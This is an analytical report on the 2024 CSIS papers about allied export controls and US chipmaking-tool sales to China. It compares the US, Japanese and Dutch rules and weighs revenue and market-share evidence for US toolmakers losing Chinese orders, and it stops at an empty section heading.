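# The 2024 CSIS papers on allied export controls and US chipmaking-tool sales to China

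## The toolmakers, the export rules and the two CSIS papers

Since 2019 the United States has used export controls, which are government limits on what companies may sell abroad, to keep China from acquiring the best tools for making computer chips. It does so because advanced chips are used in both artificial intelligence and weapons. Dutch and Japanese companies also make such tools, but their governments adopted controls later and made them less strict. This raises the question of whether the stricter US rules shifted sales in China from US firms to firms in allied countries.

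In November 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published two papers on allied export controls and US chipmaking-tool sales to China. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, published on 19 November, William Reinsch, Jack Whitney and Matthew Schleich argue that Chinese fabs (the factories that make chips) are replacing US tools, mostly with Chinese ones but also with tools from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms face weaker restrictions. Reinsch is a senior adviser at CSIS, where Whitney was a research intern and Schleich a research assistant. Two US toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the work. Both sell kinds of tool that the paper describes as under threat, so the conclusion suits them. That is a reason to check how much of the evidence comes from the industry, though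 it doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

Gregory C. Allen, who directs CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center, wrote the other CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that doesn't sell chipmaking tools, funded it, and Reinsch reviewed a draft. Allen mainly examines whether the controls sped up the development of China's own tool industry. He finds that US, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers all kept growing in China, and that US firms moved production for Chinese customers outside the United States. He mentions foreign substitution only in passing, as one drawback of half measures. The CSIS source for the claim that allied rivals took business from US firms is therefore the paper by Reinsch and colleagues. The two papers are compatible on this point, since a US firm can sell more in China every year and still lose market share there if the market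 grows faster.

### The tools and who sells them

According to Reinsch and colleagues, an average fab holds about 1,200 machines, and tools make up roughly three quarters of the capital cost of building a fab. Fabs build chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Deposition tools lay down a film, sometimes a single atom thick. Lithography tools shine light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching tools then cut that pattern into the film underneath. The fab repeats this cycle many times. Process control tools measure and inspect the wafer throughout, because a small fault in one layer can spoil every chip built on it.

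| Kind of tool | Main US sellers | Main Dutch and Japanese sellers | Chinese sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None of the three largest toolmakers | ASML (Netherlands); Japanese firms, except in the most advanced type | SMEE, far behind |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA | Tokyo Electron, Hitachi, Screen (Japan) | AMEC, Naura, Kingsemi |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Veeco | ASM (Netherlands); Tokyo Electron, Kokusai (Japan) | AMEC, Naura |
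| Process control | KLA, Applied Materials, Onto Innovation | Lasertec, Screen (Japan) | SMEE, Jingce |

In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the main lithography machines, according to CSIS's March 2023 analysis *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. ASML alone makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The three largest US toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, sell nothing that does the same job. Chinese orders for ASML scanners therefore mostly take no business from them, so a jump in ASML's sales to China is poor evidence that US firms lost anything.

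Tokyo Electron, by contrast, competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition tools, the core of what both US firms sell. It is an obvious alternative for Chinese fabs that cannot get US machines or would rather not depend on them. The Dutch company ASM, which is separate from ASML, is also a direct rival to the US firms. It holds more than half the market for atomic layer deposition, a technique that adds films one atom thick, and competes there with Lam Research. If US rules did shift sales to allied countries, the shift should be visible in the sales of firms like these.

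### From the 2019 lithography block to the October 2023 update

The US campaign against Chinese access to advanced chipmaking tools began with extreme ultraviolet equipment, which no US company makes. In July 2019, according to Reuters reporting cited in Allen's CSIS paper, US officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for the sale of this equipment to SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added SMIC to its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The restriction covered only items needed solely to produce chips at 10 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean newer processes).

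A much broader set of rules followed on 7 October 2022. They targeted Chinese production of advanced chips, which the Commerce Department defined as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, short-term memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres and below, and storage memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers. Washington issued these rules alone, though the risk that allied countries would help China replace US equipment was plain at the time. In March 2023, CSIS estimated that China would probably have needed decades to replace the lost equipment by itself, but might have needed as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. US officials reached an agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments in late January 2023. People with knowledge of it told CSIS that it included a commitment to prevent "backfilling", which means allied firms taking over sales that US firms had given up.

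The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's rules, which require a licence for 23 types of tool, took effect in July, and the Dutch ones in September. The Japanese list goes well beyond lithography and includes etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection equipment, according to *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, a 2026 note by the market researcher TrendForce.

US toolmakers were therefore restricted nine months before their Japanese competitors and eleven months before their Dutch ones. Chinese buyers used the interval to buy more tools. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston 2025) cites a Financial Times analysis of customs data that put China's tool imports at $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan. Allen and Goldston interpret the increase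 as stockpiling, which seems right. However, the total includes both ASML's scanners, which have no US rivals, and tools that do, so it doesn't show how much of the extra business would otherwise have gone to US firms.

On 17 October 2023 the United States tightened its own rules again, extending them to some older equipment, including certain immersion lithography machines. These machines use deep ultraviolet light, the generation before extreme ultraviolet, and ASML is also a leading maker of them.

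### How US controls work

Allen and Goldston sort US controls by whether they apply to an item, a buyer, a use or a service. The distinction matters because the allies copied only some of these controls.

Under controls by item, an exporter may need a licence to sell a tool that is on a published list. The October 2022 rules listed 11 types of tool that are useful only for advanced chips. The Commerce Department reviews applications to sell them to Chinese-owned companies with a "presumption of denial", which in practice is a ban.

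The Entity List is the main control that targets specific buyers. It can restrict their access to equipment that other customers in the same country may still buy freely. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on toolmakers' Chinese business, describes advanced deep ultraviolet machines as barred to specific Chinese companies but available to the rest of the country.

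Many chipmaking tools serve both old and new processes. A blanket ban on them would have ended sales for legacy chips, the ones made with older processes, and Washington meant to leave that trade open. The 2022 rules therefore control these tools by use, and whether a sale is allowed depends on what the fab produces. In CSIS's example, a US firm could sell a general-purpose tool to SMIC's 28-nanometre lines but not to its 14-nanometre lines. Enforcement depends on knowing where a machine ends up, and Reinsch and colleagues point out that customers can lie about that.

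The US persons rule controls services by barring Americans and US firms from helping advanced chip production in China without a licence, even when every machine and part involved is foreign. Toolmakers typically station teams in their customers' fabs to maintain and repair equipment, so losing the right to do this costs them service income and makes their machines less attractive to buy. The rule traditionally covered help with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the Commerce Department adopted a novel reading of the law, judging that help with advanced chips could amount to help with such weapons.

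US export controls also reach foreign companies, through two rules. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with US technology, even if they contain no US parts. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes its use in 2020, when the first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making chips designed by the Chinese firm Huawei, on the ground that TSMC's production relied heavily on US equipment. The de minimis rule covers a foreign machine if controlled US parts exceed a certain share of its value, typically 10 or 25 percent. For some lithography tools, any such part is enough.

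The US government could in principle use these two rules to hold allied toolmakers to most of the restrictions that US toolmakers face. It has been reluctant to do so because allied governments regard the product rule as an overreach. When it greatly expanded that rule in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands.

### The gap between US and allied law

The allied gap is the difference between what US toolmakers may sell or service in China and what Japanese and Dutch toolmakers may. Allen and Goldston surveyed it in March 2025. The core of their comparison came from Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, who told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the new agreement lacked three things the US rules contained. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands had published its regulations when Wolf spoke, but Allen and Goldston still found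 his description accurate two years later.

The first gap Wolf identified was that the Netherlands and Japan do not control what their citizens do to support advanced chip production. Both countries restrict services only for weapons of mass destruction or, under European Union law, certain military uses, and neither followed Washington in stretching that category to cover chips. A Japanese engineer may therefore keep equipment running in an advanced Chinese fab that a US engineer had to leave. The Dutch government, however, reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply spare parts for its systems already in China, which would narrow the gap for the most important Dutch company but not for Japanese ones.

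The agreement also produced no equivalent of the Entity List. The Netherlands cannot use export controls to bar named buyers, and the EU can bar them only through sanctions, which every member state must agree to. Japan keeps a list of foreign buyers, but it covers organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. As of March 2025 no allied government had publicly placed Chinese chip companies under controls like the US ones.

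Finally, Wolf noted that the allies had no controls aimed at China's production of its own chipmaking tools. US firms can no longer legally supply components or expertise to Chinese companies building advanced tools. A Japanese or Dutch supplier could still supply them with parts if those parts were not on its own government's list or covered by the US product rule.

Allen and Goldston also point to a difference in how officials treat licence applications. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. A Japanese toolmaker with a listed product could thus hope to get a licence, while a US firm selling the equivalent machine to a Chinese-owned fab could expect a refusal. Dutch ministers likewise described their system as country-neutral, with each application judged on its merits.

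Neither ally has anything like the foreign direct product rule, so their companies may be able to avoid export controls by producing abroad. When Japan began requiring individual licences in 2019 for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* says allied companies can likewise keep trading with China from overseas subsidiaries.

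It is debatable how much of this stems from a lack of legal authority. The Dutch government based its 2023 rules on an existing EU provision that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law. Both governments could have listed more tools, and done so sooner. Allen and Goldston leave open whether poor US diplomacy or weak political will in the allied capitals explains the delay, but they insist that a lack of authority cannot explain all of it. The gap remained in November 2025, when McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that advanced Chinese fabs were still obtaining allied tools, components and servicing, and that US companies were losing market share as a result.

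The legal gap is widest for an unlisted etching or deposition tool going to an advanced Chinese fab. Lam Research may not sell that fab the tool or send anyone to maintain it, while Tokyo Electron may do both unless the US product rule or the content test covers the tool. The gap nearly disappears for a fab that makes only legacy chips and is not on the Entity List, since US firms may also sell it general-purpose tools and maintain them. Most of China's recent expansion has been in legacy chips. If US toolmakers are losing orders from those fabs, the legal restrictions themselves cannot be the main reason.

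## How US toolmakers could lose sales to allied and Chinese rivals

Reinsch and colleagues use the term "design-out" for the replacement of US tools in Chinese fabs with tools from China or third countries. They argue that US export controls cause design-out both by forbidding some sales and by convincing Chinese buyers that US firms are risky suppliers. This distrust matters most at legacy fabs, where Lam Research can legally sell the same kinds of tools as Tokyo Electron but could still lose the order.

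### An illustrative order for an etching tool

In mid-2024, a hypothetical Chinese memory chipmaker on the Entity List wants a general-purpose etching tool for a line that makes advanced storage memory. This example uses the actual rules that applied before December 2024.

Lam Research would have needed a US licence to ship the tool and could have expected a refusal. Building it outside the United States would not have helped, because the US persons rule applies wherever the tool is made. The same rule would have kept Lam from installing the tool or repairing Lam machines that the fab already owned.

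Tokyo Electron would have looked at Japanese law first. If the tool was one of the 23 types on Japan's list, the company had to apply for a licence, though officials did not start from a presumption of denial. If the tool was not on the list, Japan generally required no licence. Tokyo Electron then had to check whether US technology or parts brought the tool under US law. If not, it could deliver and install the tool and station Japanese engineers in the fab to maintain it. It only had to keep American employees off the job, because the US persons rule also covers Americans who work for foreign companies.

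Putting a company on the Entity List does not always ban sales to it. After the Commerce Department listed SMIC in 2020, it still judged license applications case by case unless the tool was useful only for the newest chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that one toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The department approved 110, refused 22, returned 32 without action and had yet to decide the other 32. A second toolmaker won approval for 39 of its 66 applications. Tokyo Electron's advantage at SMIC's legacy lines may therefore have been speed as much as permission, since a Japanese firm selling an unlisted tool does not have to wait for a license decision.

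### Sales and servicing that US law forbids

The best evidence that US firms lose orders because of the legal bar comes from sales data that the House committee obtained from the five leading toolmakers. Between 2022 and 2024, sales by Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to Chinese companies on US restricted lists fell by 56 percent, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold these companies $1.23 billion of equipment, against $786 million for the three US firms together. Some of the allied increase probably comes from additions to the lists, such as YMTC, China's largest maker of storage memory, which Washington put on the Entity List only in December 2022. But those additions should also have raised the US total, which fell.

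Lam may have recovered some of its lost sales by selling to other Chinese companies, so Tokyo Electron did not necessarily win everything that US firms lost. Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to all the companies that would be on them by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that newer companies, which Washington had not yet listed, took over work from the listed ones and bought the tools for it.

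Applied Materials' chief financial officer, Brice Hill, estimated that US restrictions had cumulatively closed roughly 10 percent of the Chinese market to the company in fiscal 2024 and more than double that in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Rivals could have gained at most that share from the legal restrictions alone, and the estimate comes from a company with an interest in how large it is.

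US firms also lost access to their customers' advanced production lines. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research firm, wrote in November 2022 that US suppliers had pulled their support engineers from those lines. Besides making repairs, toolmakers help plan facilities and train staff, and sometimes do contract research with the customer on new production processes, according to Allen's CSIS paper. A firm that does this work presumably learns early what the fab will buy next.

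It is unclear how many orders US toolmakers lost after the engineers left. In August 2024 Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group argued that Japanese competitors, whose staff could stay, had "gained tremendously in China market share". Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* reports the remark but gives no figures to support it. Allied toolmakers also face limits on servicing. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for US licences to send items to two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. The Commerce Department had approved none of the applications that the House committee reviewed. ASML can send most items from the Netherlands without a US licence, but it evidently wanted to send some from its US operations.

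### Buyers who fear the next set of rules

A fab that buys a complex machine will need parts and maintenance for years. If it expects Washington to cut off that support, it has a reason to choose another supplier, even if the purchase is legal today.

The clearest case is YMTC, which began a campaign in 2019 to remove US technology from its production. The campaign occupied more than 800 people full-time at the company and its suppliers, according to Nikkei Asia reporting that Allen cites. YMTC faced no significant US export controls at the time, but it was reacting to the US decision a year earlier to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from US chips. In April 2024 a YMTC investor told the Financial Times that the company uses Chinese equipment if it is good enough, then tries "countries other than the US", and otherwise develops the tool with a supplier. Reinsch and colleagues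 treat this as a summary of China's general strategy, but one investor's account of one company is limited evidence for that.

The CSIS paper's argument has some independent support. In *China Semicap*, a note from the equity research firm Bernstein, Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) conclude that from 2018 to 2024 Chinese fabs' priority was "to de-Americanize rather than fully localize". That priority would favour a Japanese tool over an American one wherever no good Chinese tool existed.

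Allied toolmakers can also encourage Chinese customers' fear of future US restrictions. Industry participants told Reinsch and colleagues that some foreign firms cited that risk as a reason to buy from them instead of US competitors.

But fear of future controls can also increase US sales for a while. A buyer who expects a ban next year may order as much as possible now. Allen thinks this is the most likely explanation for the rapid growth of foreign toolmakers' Chinese revenue, and he cites a Lam Research executive who in August 2024 described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. Chinese buyers may have been stockpiling US tools in 2023 and 2024 before changing suppliers, so strong sales in those years don't show that they trusted US firms.

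### US firms that hold back from lawful sales

Reinsch and colleagues also argue that some US firms turn down legal Chinese business because the rules are hard to follow and mistakes are expensive. They quote a public comment to the Commerce Department warning that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the October 2022 rules, and that other companies would restrict legitimate trade to be safe. Applied Materials' shares fell by as much as 8.3 percent after a November 2023 report that it faced a criminal investigation over sales to SMIC. Reinsch and colleagues also cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, which found that US firms became more likely to end relationships even with Chinese customers that the controls did not target.

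Excessive caution seems plausible for small suppliers without a large legal department, but less so for the biggest toolmakers. Two toolmakers filed 262 licence applications for SMIC and its affiliates within four years, and Lam more than doubled its sales to Chinese companies that ended up on US lists.

### Foreign tools without US parts

The de minimis rule depends on a tool's US content, which gives Japanese toolmakers a reason to buy parts outside the United States. Suppose an etching tool sells for $4 million, contains $1.2 million of controlled US parts and faces a 25 percent limit. Its US content is 30 percent, so US rules apply. If the toolmaker replaces $300,000 of those parts with Japanese ones, the US content falls to 22.5 percent and the tool escapes the content test. The toolmaker can then advertise that Chinese buyers don't need to worry about US restrictions. In that case,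 US suppliers lose the parts sale and US toolmakers lose the tool sale.

The evidence that foreign toolmakers are removing US components to win Chinese sales is thin. One person in the industry told Reinsch and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was doing this and advertising its products as outside US authority, and suggested the practice was widespread. Other participants described foreign suppliers that advertised their non-US inputs to attract Chinese customers. The paper does not name the companies or products, or give the number of tools changed.

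Removing US parts also gives less protection than such advertising implies, because the foreign direct product rule can still apply to the tool. The House committee argues that Washington could apply that rule to any foreign chipmaking tool, since all of them contain chips made with US technology. Japanese tools fall outside the rule mainly because Washington has chosen to exempt them.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

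Several US toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that they quickly lost market share in Chinese fabs to suppliers from third countries after the controls began. Reinsch and colleagues do not name the toolmakers or say how much share they lost or to whom. They call the evidence preliminary and concede that public data is too sparse to estimate the extent of the shift and lacks detailed figures on toolmakers' gains and losses of market share in China.

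The paper suggests that companies avoid talking about design-out because it might worry investors. That may well be true, but the same companies have a reason to stress their losses when they speak to a Washington think tank, because they would benefit if the US government relaxed its rules or pressed allies to tighten theirs. Readers cannot tell whether the paper's two funders were among the companies interviewed.

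The claim that US toolmakers are losing sales to foreign rivals is much stronger for restricted buyers than for legacy fabs. The House committee found that US firms were losing ground to allied ones among restricted buyers, even though it wants tighter controls. For fabs that US firms may freely supply, the YMTC campaign shows that at least one important buyer acted out of fear, but no public evidence shows how many others did. CSIS's later commentary *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* repeats the toolmakers' claim that their Chinese sales would have grown much faster without design-out, but it quotes the 2024 paper for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

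Import data also give reason to doubt that the shift towards Japan was large. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Japan Semi Equipment*, another Bernstein note, that Japanese firms supplied 28.1 percent of China's imported tools on average in 2021 to 2023 and 28.6 percent in 2024 and 2025, after adjusting for the fall of the yen. These totals include tools that no US firm makes, so a shift in etching or deposition might not show up in them. But a general move from US to Japanese suppliers should have raised the Japanese share more.

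### Sales lost to Chinese toolmakers

Reinsch and colleagues think Chinese toolmakers gain more from design-out than allied ones do. Some companies told them that officials require Chinese fabs to buy most of their equipment from a "white list" of domestic suppliers, even where US tools would produce fewer faulty chips. Pan reported in the South China Morning Post article *Tech war* that Chinese fabs have an unwritten rule that local tools should make up at least 70 percent of a production line. According to van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, Beijing reportedly now approves fab expansions only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese. Li (2026) reported in November, in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, that YMTC is aiming for 70 percent Chinese tools, though it still depends on foreign ones for its advanced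 memory.

Export controls are only one reason China is replacing foreign chipmaking tools. Allen notes that a 2015 Chinese government roadmap already set targets for doing so, including a 30 percent Chinese share of equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025. Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the broad US controls. The controls also hurt Chinese toolmakers by cutting off their legal supply of US components and expertise.

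Reinsch and colleagues reply, in effect, that the official targets had little effect while fabs could still buy the best foreign machines. Chinese chipmakers often ignored the policy and bought US tools because those tools were better. The two arguments are partly compatible. Beijing wanted its fabs to buy Chinese tools long before 2022, and the controls gave the fabs a commercial reason to do so. Allen accepts that the controls increased the desire to buy Chinese tools, but he doubts that this desire alone was enough to make Chinese toolmakers grow faster.

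Rules that favour Chinese suppliers exclude Japanese and Dutch tools as well as US ones. Even if Japan and the Netherlands had copied every US control in 2022, US toolmakers would still have lost sales to Chinese rivals under these rules. The losses would probably have been larger, because Chinese fabs would have had fewer foreign alternatives.

### How much of China's demand Chinese firms supply

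Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of China's market in 2023 vary widely. Allen put it at 9.6 percent and noted Bernstein's estimate of 15 percent. The House committee gave 14 percent. Reinsch and colleagues reported that the share rose from 21 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023. They also cited an analysis by Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker, in which Chinese firms won 47 percent of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders from January to August 2023.

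The latest figures also differ. In January 2026, TrendForce reported data from the China Semiconductor Industry Association showing a Chinese share of 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Lin and colleagues estimated 16 and 21 percent for those years, and in a Bernstein note from the same month they forecast 26 percent for 2026.

Much of this disagreement arises because the figures count different things. Lee (2026), in *One in Three Tools in Chinese Fabs Is "Made in China"*, an article in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews, cites two 2025 figures from the Chinese research firm Jiwei. Chinese toolmakers received about 23 percent of what Chinese companies spent on new tools, but they had made 35 percent of the tools installed in Chinese fabs.

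| Source | Year | Chinese share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 2023 | 9.6% | Value of tools bought by customers operating in China |
| House committee | 2023 | 14% | Share of the Chinese market |
| Reinsch and colleagues | 2022 and 2023 | 21% and 40% | "Localization rate", with no method given |
| Huatai Securities, in Reinsch and colleagues | January–August 2023 | 47% | Tenders won |
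| Lin and colleagues | 2024 and 2025 | 16% and 21% | Value of wafer-processing tools |
| Lin and colleagues | 2026 (forecast) | 26% | Value of wafer-processing tools |
| Jiwei, in Lee | 2025 | 23% | Value of new purchases |
| Jiwei, in Lee | 2025 | 35% | Tools installed |

Chinese firms' share is higher when measured by number of machines than by value because they mostly supply the cheaper kinds of tool and charge less for them. They have hardly entered the market for lithography machines, which are among the most expensive tools in a fab. In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) put Chinese firms' share of world sales in 2025 at 0.2 percent in lithography, 10.2 percent in etching and cleaning, and 9.8 percent in deposition.

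It is less certain which machines the 35 percent covers, but they are probably the ones installed during 2025. Lee describes the figure as a share of all the tools already in Chinese fabs, but that share rarely changes so fast. If the total number of tools had grown by a fifth in 2025, about 85 percent of the added tools would have had to be Chinese to raise the share from 25 to 35 percent. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) can be read either way.

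Timing also makes tenders a poor guide to revenue. Lin and colleagues note that most Chinese toolmakers record a sale about a year after receiving the order, so in a growing market their tender wins run ahead of their revenue. Tender counts also give an inexpensive cleaning tool the same weight as a scanner.

Allen's and Bernstein's figures differ partly because they differ in scope. Allen counts purchases by all customers operating in China, which would include foreign-owned fabs that are under less pressure to buy Chinese tools. Bernstein counts only wafer-processing tools, leaving out those for assembling and packaging chips.

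The 40 percent that Reinsch and colleagues give for 2023 is hard to defend on any of these measures. Even the industry association's figure was only 25 percent a year later, and nobody reports that the Chinese share fell sharply in between. The technology news site Innovation Origins also reported that the share doubled to over 40 percent, but over two years instead of one, and with some kinds of tool above 50 percent. The 40 percent figure may come from a narrower group of tools or buyers. As a share of spending, it is far too high, since Bernstein's estimate did not reach 21 percent until 2025.

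Mixing shares by value with shares by tool count also makes the rise in Chinese toolmakers' share look steeper than it was. The CSIS commentary compares a share of 10 to 15 percent before the controls with 25 to 35 percent in 2024 and 2025. The earlier range resembles the estimates by value, while the later one matches the count of installed tools. Bernstein's charts show a slower climb by value, from 7 percent in 2021 to 14 percent in 2023 and 21 percent in 2025. The share still tripled in four years, though Bernstein has been too optimistic about Chinese toolmakers before, and some of its earlier charts projected 36 percent for 2026, ten points above its current forecast.

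Foreign toolmakers have not lost sales overall, but Chinese toolmakers are growing faster. Lin and colleagues estimate that China's imports of wafer-processing tools rose by 3 percent in 2025 to $39.2 billion, while Chinese toolmakers' revenue rose by 49 percent to $11 billion. The Chinese gains are largest in the types of tools where US firms have the most sales to lose. By value, Chinese companies supplied 31 percent of China's dry etching tools, which cut with gas instead of liquid, and 27 percent of its deposition tools in 2025. In process control, where KLA is strong, the Chinese share reached 10 percent for the first time.

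## What the sales figures show

Readers can use toolmakers' financial reports to partly check what US firms told Reinsch and colleagues about losing Chinese business. Listed companies disclose how much of their revenue comes from China, but not which orders they lost or who won them.

### Revenue growth from 2016 to 2024

Allen's CSIS paper adds up the China revenue, excluding Taiwan, that the world's six largest toolmakers disclose in their financial reports. The six are Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing machines. Allen finds that the three US firms' combined revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. ASML and the two Japanese companies also did better in China than elsewhere.

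The controls had not shut US toolmakers out of China by 2024. US firms may still have lost orders to rivals, whose sales were also rising.

### Early buying and delayed orders

Allen attributes this growth mainly to early buying, which Washington encouraged by saying from 2022 that it would update the controls every year. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon, because fabs were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. Allen takes this to mean that many of the machines were still uninstalled.

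Some toolmakers gave the House Select Committee on the CCP a different explanation: chipmakers outside China cut their investment in 2023, and the toolmakers made up for it by filling Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Applied Materials' results fit this account. TrendForce's *Overview of the Latest Financial Reports from the Top Five Equipment Giants* (2024) reports a quarter in which the company's Chinese revenue doubled while its total revenue fell by less than 1 percent. Its sales elsewhere must have dropped by about as much as its Chinese sales rose.

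Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for design-out. A fab that rushed to buy US tools in 2023 still wanted them, at least for the moment. We can't infer from a 2023 delivery on a 2021 order what the buyer thought of US suppliers after the October 2022 rules.

Allen also argues that the controls changed the mix of tools China bought more than total demand for tools. Chinese fabs bought fewer advanced tools and more legacy ones, while the advanced tools went to places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from global wafer demand and does not much care where fabs process the wafers. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, had said much the same in October 2022.

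This is reassuring for US toolmakers only if the Chinese fab fails to expand. If that fab cannot buy an etching tool from Lam and has no alternative, a Taiwanese fab may end up making the chips and buying the tool from Lam instead. But if Tokyo Electron supplies the Chinese fab, the chips still get made in China and nobody in Taiwan needs the extra tool. How much US firms recover elsewhere therefore depends partly on the gap between US and allied export controls.

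### US tools shipped from other countries

Allen compared the three US toolmakers' revenue from China with the value of all chipmaking tools exported from the United States to China, to examine where the firms' Chinese sales came from. He excluded revenue from services and unrelated businesses such as display equipment. The ratio of revenue to exports rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 1.5 in 2020, and from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024.

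Exports from US soil could have accounted for about 90 percent of the three firms' Chinese sales at a ratio of 1.1, and for at most a third at 3.1. The true shares are probably lower, because the export data also include tools that other companies made in the United States.

Industry sources told Allen that US firms originally did this largely as a legal way to avoid controls that covered only exports from the United States. In 2020 Wallace told analysts that a new rule would affect the tools KLA made in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to major expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest factory in Malaysia.

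The ratio kept rising after October 2022, even though the US persons rule should have weakened that motive by making foreign production useless for supplying advanced Chinese fabs. One likely reason is that Chinese customers had begun to demand foreign production. Allen's sources say these customers now require US and other foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to remove US citizens from their supply chains.

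The ratio has some limits as evidence of offshoring. A machine built in California and shipped through a warehouse in Singapore may not appear in the data as an export to China, so some of the increase could reflect shipping routes. Allen also gives no equivalent ratio for Taiwan or South Korea. If the ratio rose there too, lower costs or being closer to Asian customers might explain more of the change than export controls do. The timing does point to the controls, since most of the increase came after 2020.

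The ratio also can't show whether US firms lost market share. A Lam tool built in Malaysia is still a Lam sale, even though production has moved out of the United States, so a drop in US exports to China is poor evidence that US toolmakers are losing customers. Japan's share of Chinese tool imports, which barely changed between 2021 and 2025, is a better measure because the new US-owned factories that Allen describes are not in Japan.

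### Market share among the leading toolmakers

If a market doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion while US firms' sales rise from $4 billion to $6 billion, their sales grow by half, but their share drops from 40 to 30 percent.

The House committee's report of 7 October 2025 has the best public data for checking whether this happened. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron in fiscal 2024, up 66 percent from 2022. That was 39 percent of the companies' worldwide revenue, compared with about 25 percent two years earlier.

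The $38 billion can be roughly divided by company. The committee states that Lam's $3.7 billion of sales to one group of Chinese companies made up 59 percent of its Chinese revenue, which puts that revenue at about $6.3 billion. The same method gives $5.8 billion for Tokyo Electron. ASML's figure is less certain. It comes from the committee's worldwide totals and the shares of revenue reported in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Those shares were 44 percent for Tokyo Electron and 36 percent for ASML. Applied Materials and KLA account for the rest.

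| Company | Estimated Chinese sales, fiscal 2024 | Part of the five firms' total | Part without ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials and KLA | $14.4 billion | 38% | 54% |
| Lam Research | $6.3 billion | 17% | 24% |
| Tokyo Electron | $5.8 billion | 15% | 22% |
| ASML | $11.5 billion | 30% | – |

The three US firms had a larger share of the five companies' Chinese sales in 2022 than in 2024. Between those years, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers more than tripled, but the committee found that these sales grew by only half as a share of the two firms' Chinese revenue. Their total Chinese revenue must therefore have at least doubled, to about $17 billion. This implies that the US share fell from at least 62 percent in 2022 to about 55 percent in 2024.

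ASML could account for all of this apparent loss of market share, which US toolmakers complain about. The share of ASML's lithography machines that went to China rose from 29 percent in 2022 to 59 percent in 2024, and no US firm sells a substitute. Suppose that in 2022 ASML's sales in China were $4.5 billion and Tokyo Electron's were $4 billion, which would fit the committee's totals. US firms would then have made 78 percent of the sales outside ASML in both years, and Tokyo Electron would have taken no market share from them.

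Differences in accounting also make small changes hard to interpret. Tokyo Electron's fiscal 2024 ended in March of that year and ASML's in December, so the figures cover different stages of the buying rush. The committee also converted yen at a single exchange rate, which makes Tokyo Electron's growth look faster than it was in dollars because the yen weakened over the period. The table covers only five companies and leaves out Chinese toolmakers and smaller allied ones such as ASM and Kokusai.

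### Buyers on US restricted lists

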